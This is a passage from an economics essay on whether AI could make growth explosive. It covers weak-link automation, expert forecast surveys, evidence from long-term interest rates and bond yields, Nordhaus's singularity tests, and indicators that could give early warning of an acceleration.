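Charles Jones agrees that growth could explode once machines have taken over the weak links, but expects this to take much longer. He points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 robot race. He also notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. In research, Jones says, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly,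 but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. These examples show that partial automation can take a long time to replace people, but they are weak evidence about machines that could do the whole job.

### Escaping land and escaping labour

Britain's industrialisation is an encouraging precedent for people who expect AI to raise growth, because coal and steam made production depend less on land. AI might do the same for labour. One equation describes both cases. If TFP grows at a constant rate and the economy can expand every other input in step with output, then

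growth of output = TFP growth ÷ exponent of the fixed input

In a Malthusian economy, the fixed input was land, and population grew with output. In a modern economy with a constant population, the fixed input is labour, and capital grows with output. If machines replaced people entirely, natural resources would become the fixed input. Conversable Economist similarly argues that AI will not create more land.

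With TFP growing at the post-war American rate of 1.2% a year, the equation gives the following.

| Exponent of the fixed input | Growth of output a year |
|---|---|
| 0.65 (labour's average share since 1950) | 1.8% |
| 0.35 | 3.4% |
| 0.10 | 12% |
| 0.04 | 30% |

Land's exponent in England fell by nearly half during industrialisation. If labour's exponent fell by the same proportion, from 0.65 to 0.35, growth would almost double but would still be far from explosive. For growth to reach 30%, labour's exponent would have to fall by a much larger proportion than land's did, unless TFP growth also rose.

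The equation assumes that inputs substitute for one another fairly easily, with an elasticity of one. If tasks are weak links, meaning that the least productive ones limit total output, labour's share of income could stay high until machines had taken over nearly all the work. The share of income going to England's landowners fell long before land became unimportant, so labour's share could also fall early, though this is not certain.

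The parallel also does not extend to who benefits. In the Malthusian economy, population growth kept income per person flat. If machines multiply instead of people, output per person could rise enormously. Most people could still earn a living by working when land became less important, but if labour becomes unimportant, people who own no capital lose their main source of income, and average output would be a poor measure of their living standards.

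### What GDP would show ten years beforehand

How likely an observer is to get a warning depends on how automation approaches the last tasks. The table shows what the growth rate would be ten years before it first reaches 10% a year. All the figures except those in the computing row come from the simple examples above.

| Model | Growth ten years before it reaches 10% |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of remaining tasks a year, then suddenly master the rest | 2% |
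| Machines take over 1% of all original tasks a year | about 7% |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like computing | about 6% |
| Machines do everything, cost as much as today's capital and steadily improve | about 5% |
| Cheap machines suddenly become able to replace nearly all workers, as in the fastest version of Erdil and Besiroglu's case | about 2% |

The table has no row for Benjamin Jones and Liu's balanced path because growth on it never accelerates. If the balance broke down suddenly, GDP ten years earlier would look as steady as it does now. The table also omits Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, in which growth stays below about 3% until late this century, whether explosive growth or near-stagnation follows.

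Gradual automation would give plenty of warning, since a jump in growth from 2% to 6% would soon stand out from the usual noise. In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, by contrast, growth rises by only half a percentage point by 2075. With yearly noise of 1.5 percentage points, confirming that rise would take about 36 years of data, even if it happened all at once.

An observer who saw 6% growth still could not infer that 30% was coming. If some essential tasks always need people, growth also rises at first, for the same reasons, but later falls. To tell which path the economy was on, the observer would have to know which tasks machines still could not do and whether they ever would, and GDP contains no information about either.

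## Forecasts, market prices and early signs of an AI-driven acceleration

GDP could look steady until shortly before an AI-driven acceleration, so anticipating one requires other evidence. This includes expert forecasts, figures that track AI directly, and bond prices, which reflect what investors expect. Most experts currently forecast only slightly faster growth, and economists disagree about how to interpret bond prices.

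### Small gains and explosive growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of how much AI will add to TFP growth. Daron Acemoglu's is among the lowest, at around 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate.

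In estimates like these, when some tasks become cheaper, TFP rises by roughly their share of total costs times the average saving. If AI saves 14% on tasks that make up 5% of costs, TFP rises by 0.7%, or 0.07 points a year over a decade. If it saves 30% on tasks that make up 30% of costs, TFP rises by 9%, or about 0.9 points a year. Acemoglu gets a small estimate because he thinks most tasks now exposed to AI are worth little, or that AI cannot yet do them reliably.

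Either way, the gain is only a shift in the level of output. Aghion and Bunel say that even their larger boost to growth will probably fade unless AI also automates the search for new ideas. They started from ratings of the tasks that GPT-4, released in 2023, could help with. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note more generally that low estimates consider only such models, while high ones assume AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task and then improves itself.

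Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are among those who take the high estimates seriously. They think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disagreements come less from differences in technical knowledge than from how people read the history of technology. An early example they give of a confident reading is that of the American historian Henry Adams, who turned the steady doubling of coal output into a general law of acceleration. In 1909, four years before British coal output peaked, he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

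### What experts forecast for 2030 and 2050

Karger and colleagues also ran the most detailed recent survey, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 members of the public.

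Respondents forecast average US GDP growth over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, both unconditionally and assuming that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The table gives the median forecasts.

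| Group (number answering) | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (64) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (47) | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters (35) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public (261) | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists expect GDP growth in the late 2040s to be about one percentage point higher than in the two long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison, which are 1.3% and 1.6% a year. The economists' forecast is close to the actual growth rate from 2021 to 2025, which was about 2.4% a year.

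The economists' doubts are mostly about the economy rather than AI progress, since they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% probability. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist forecasts 2% growth by 2050 if progress is slow and 2.8% if it is moderate. Weighting the three scenarios by the economists' average probabilities gives 2.6%, close to their direct forecast of 2.5%. Certainty about rapid progress would raise the forecast by only about one point, leaving it far below explosive growth.

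The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters differ mostly because they disagree about how capable AI will become, and O'Neill and colleagues explain the range of estimates in a similar way. In the survey, however, differences over what very capable AI would do to the economy accounted for more of the disagreement about long-run outcomes. The economists' most common reason for modest forecasts was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. That reasoning would have worked well throughout the computer age but not in Britain in 1822.

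The survey is less informative about extreme outcomes. Under rapid progress, the economists' median estimate of the 90th percentile for growth in 2045–2049 was 7%. The researchers capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts, so the pooled results do not show how likely respondents thought 30% growth was. They also invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the economists in the final sample came from the group chosen for being well known.

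The near-term forecasts will also be hard to check. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a five-year average has a standard error of 0.9 points. That is larger than the 0.8-point gap between the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 with and without rapid AI progress.

### Long-term interest rates

Investors have a financial reason to forecast accurately. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore argue that long-term real interest rates should show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. They consider two outcomes, human extinction and growth in world GDP above 30% a year. Expecting either should push rates up, because people have less reason to save if they expect to die or to become rich.

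In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that investors were badly underestimating it. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were not yet visible in interest rates as of March 2026.

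Investors could also think explosive growth is possible but unlikely, because a small probability of it has little effect on long-term rates. Suppose growth is 2% a year for twenty years, then either stays at 2% or jumps to 30% for the next ten. In the equation r = ρ + θg, let impatience, ρ, be 1% and θ be 1. The real yield on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end is then as follows.

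| Chance of explosive growth | Real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

If investors see a 10% chance of explosive growth, a thirty-year bond keeps its full value in nine cases out of ten, so its price should fall by at most a tenth. That would raise its annual yield by about a third of a percentage point, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

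The method also depends on growth and interest rates moving together in practice. Chow and colleagues find that they do at horizons of ten to twenty years in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. However, their American series starts in 1999, so by 2022 it included only four complete twenty-year periods, which overlapped almost entirely. They add evidence from patents and from surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Several earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship.

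### Bond yields when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in yields instead of their level. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors learn something about AI's future from a release, long-term yields should move around that date.

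Yields on American government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, changes as large as the real ones would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. Over a 30-day window, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

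They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The site's median date for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group. For those releases, the probability of a result that large by chance was under 1% with the shorter window and 4% with the longer one.

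The simplest reading is that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption. With θ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If the effects added up, thirty releases would have lowered it by 1.47 points, enough to cut a 2% growth rate by about three quarters. Alternatively, each release could have made investors think extinction or unlimited plenty less likely. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these effects seem surprisingly large and that the underlying model makes implausible assumptions.

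Other events could also explain the changes in yields. The thirty windows of about sixty trading days fall within 38 months, so an average day lies in more than two of them. OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi show that yields still fall around the good-news releases when they drop any three dates or control for economic surprises, although some of these results lose statistical significance. The S&P 500 and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved no differently than around random dates. This is more puzzling because, although AI news can move stock prices in either direction, investors who learned something important about AI might have been expected to reprice Nvidia.

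### Why good news could lower yields

Faster growth can coincide with lower yields if only some people gain from it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca that models growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In the model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people who determine the price of safe bonds may earn lower wages, so they save more even as the economy booms. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI could also lower rates by enriching households that save much of what they gain.

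In the post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig also question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. In their explanation, faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should also have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of that, apart from some movement early in the period they studied.

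Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This difference would make sense if investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how good it is, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

The direction of a change in yields is a poor guide to expected growth, because rates could rise if investors expect a boom or fall if they expect a boom that benefits other people. In a 2026 paper that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Wachter and Wachter argue that the scale of investment by technology companies, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected GDP growth with large uncertainty. But the spending mainly reflects the expectations of those companies, which may also be investing to keep up with one another.

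### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed using the national accounts to look for signs of an approaching acceleration. In a 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2021, he asked whether the economy was nearing a "singularity", after which growth would rise without limit. In his model, this happens if computers and software can easily replace other inputs. Firms would then spend a growing share of income on computers and software, capital's total share of income would climb towards 100%, and productivity growth would speed up.

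Most of his tests came out negative, including the one for faster productivity growth, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software within capital were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away.

In newer figures, the recent pickup in productivity growth and the fall in labour's share of income fit Nordhaus's model, but the falling share of income that pays for computers does not. And capital's share has risen so slowly since 1950 that, at the same pace, it would take another four centuries to reach 90%.

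The tests would be better at detecting a gradual approach than a sudden one. If machines abruptly became able to do nearly everything, income shares would shift only as the change happened. The tests could also miss an acceleration that started in research, because better ideas can raise growth even while production still depends on weak links and spending on computers falls as a share of income.

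### Revenue, adoption and research done by AI

AI companies' revenue figures are available much sooner than good productivity figures, but adding them up exaggerates the industry's output. Suppose an app company earns $10 billion from consumers and pays $6 billion of it to a model developer, which pays $4 billion to a data centre. Their combined revenue is $20 billion, but they have produced at most $10 billion of value. If the customers are businesses, GDP rises only when they use the service to produce more. Companies also often report annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which overstates the year's revenue if that month was unusually good.

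Business adoption of AI can rise quickly with little change in how firms work. In a survey of whether firms use AI, a firm that occasionally drafts emails with it counts the same as one that has reorganised around it. Adoption also cannot exceed 100%, so any boost to growth that comes only from more firms adopting AI must end.

Measures of AI's abilities relate more directly to the cause of a possible acceleration. O'Neill and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but they caution that the trend may not hold for real-world work. On Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Over 1,900 forecasters have answered that question, compared with only 144 for one on when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year.

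AI developers are well placed to see whether AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, but AI can do a large share of their research without making it much faster. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes half of that coding instantaneous, the project takes 80% as long, a speedup of only 25%. Developers also have commercial reasons to report impressive numbers, and outsiders can rarely check how they decided which work to credit to AI.

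Even a real speedup may not sustain itself, because each improvement can make the next one harder to find. Suppose each doubling in AI's abilities makes research twice as fast, but each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third just under 7, and all later doublings would occur within four years of the start. If each doubling instead makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the second takes nearly 14 months and the third 16, so progress slows down.

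Doubling times alone cannot show whether AI progress is sustaining itself, since developers have also been buying more computers and hiring more people. A better test would be whether progress speeds up while computing power and staff stay constant. Even a self-sustaining loop within AI research would raise growth in the wider economy only if the resulting systems could do enough of that economy's work.

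### How much warning a growing sector gives

Suppose AI-related production makes up 1% of output and doubles every year at constant prices, while the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year. The sector adds about one percentage point to growth in the first year, two in the second and nearly four in the third.

| Year | AI sector | Rest of the economy | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
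| 0 | 1 | 99 | |
| 1 | 2 | 101 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 103 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 105 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 107 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 109 | 14.7% |
| 6 | 64 | 111 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 37.7% |

In this example, growth is still an unsurprising 3% six years before it becomes explosive. The faster the sector doubles, the less time there is to recognise the change.

| Sector's doubling time | Sector's share when total growth reaches 4% | Years from 4% growth to 10% growth |
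|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 2.0% | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 5.1% | 4.8 |
| 3 years | 8.3% | 8.1 |
| 5 years | 15.5% | 18.4 |

With yearly noise of 1.5 points, economists need a little over two years to confirm that growth has risen from 2% to 4%. If the sector doubles every year, growth reaches 10% in about the same time. Economists would probably notice the rise somewhat sooner, because growth would keep increasing while they waited, but revisions and publication delays would offset part of that gain. If the sector doubles every five years, growth would reach 10% well over a decade after they had confirmed the rise.

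Watching the sector itself gives an earlier signal. If it doubles every year, someone who starts tracking it at 0.1% of output has about four and a half years before total growth reaches 4%. But it also gives more false alarms, because most new industries slow down while they are still small.

Falling prices can keep a fast-growing sector small in the national accounts. Statisticians calculate a sector's contribution to growth by multiplying the growth of its output by its share of spending. If a sector accounts for 1% of spending and its price halves each time its output doubles, people spend the same amount on it as before, so its share stays at 1% and its contribution doesn't rise. The table shows approximate contributions, in percentage points, for a sector whose output doubles every year.

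| Yearly change in the sector's price | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 30% fall | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 50% fall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% fall that statisticians miss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the accounts correctly show that the sector is not speeding up growth, because each extra unit is worth less to buyers than the one before. In the last row, they wrongly show the same thing, because statisticians who do not notice that AI services have become better or cheaper will record constant spending as constant output. Free services have a similar effect, because there is no sale to count. Measures of AI use avoid this problem, but unless adjusted, they give a trivial question the same weight as a valuable discovery.

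### Telling a one-time gain from a lasting change

Output is the slowest indicator of whether AI has permanently changed the growth rate. If AI adds one percentage point to growth during the ten years firms spend adopting it, output data cannot distinguish a permanent rise from a temporary one until adoption ends. With noise of 1.5 percentage points, it then takes about nine more years to tell whether growth has fallen back.

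Data on AI adoption could shorten that wait by showing when the easy gains should run out. If productivity growth stays high for several years after most firms have started using AI heavily, a one-time saving becomes a less likely explanation. Data on how heavily firms use AI would help more than a count of the firms that have tried it. This test will be possible sooner if AI spreads quickly.

The share of firms' budgets spent on AI could signal an acceleration within about five to ten years. If that share rises steadily even as AI becomes cheaper, firms are probably finding new tasks for it faster than the old ones are losing value. A few years of increases would not be enough evidence, because the share spent on computers rose only briefly. Rising pay for work that AI cannot do would indicate which tasks might eventually stop the acceleration.

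The most direct evidence of an AI-driven acceleration would come from research outside the AI industry. Cheaper office work raises the level of output once, but if researchers kept finding useful ideas at a faster rate, growth could stay higher for much longer. Counts of patents and published papers measure this poorly, because AI can increase both without producing more discoveries. Crop yields, the cost of energy and the number of effective new medicines would be better measures, but field trials, construction and clinical testing all take years. An acceleration in science might therefore take most of a decade to show up in these figures, even if researchers noticed it much earlier.
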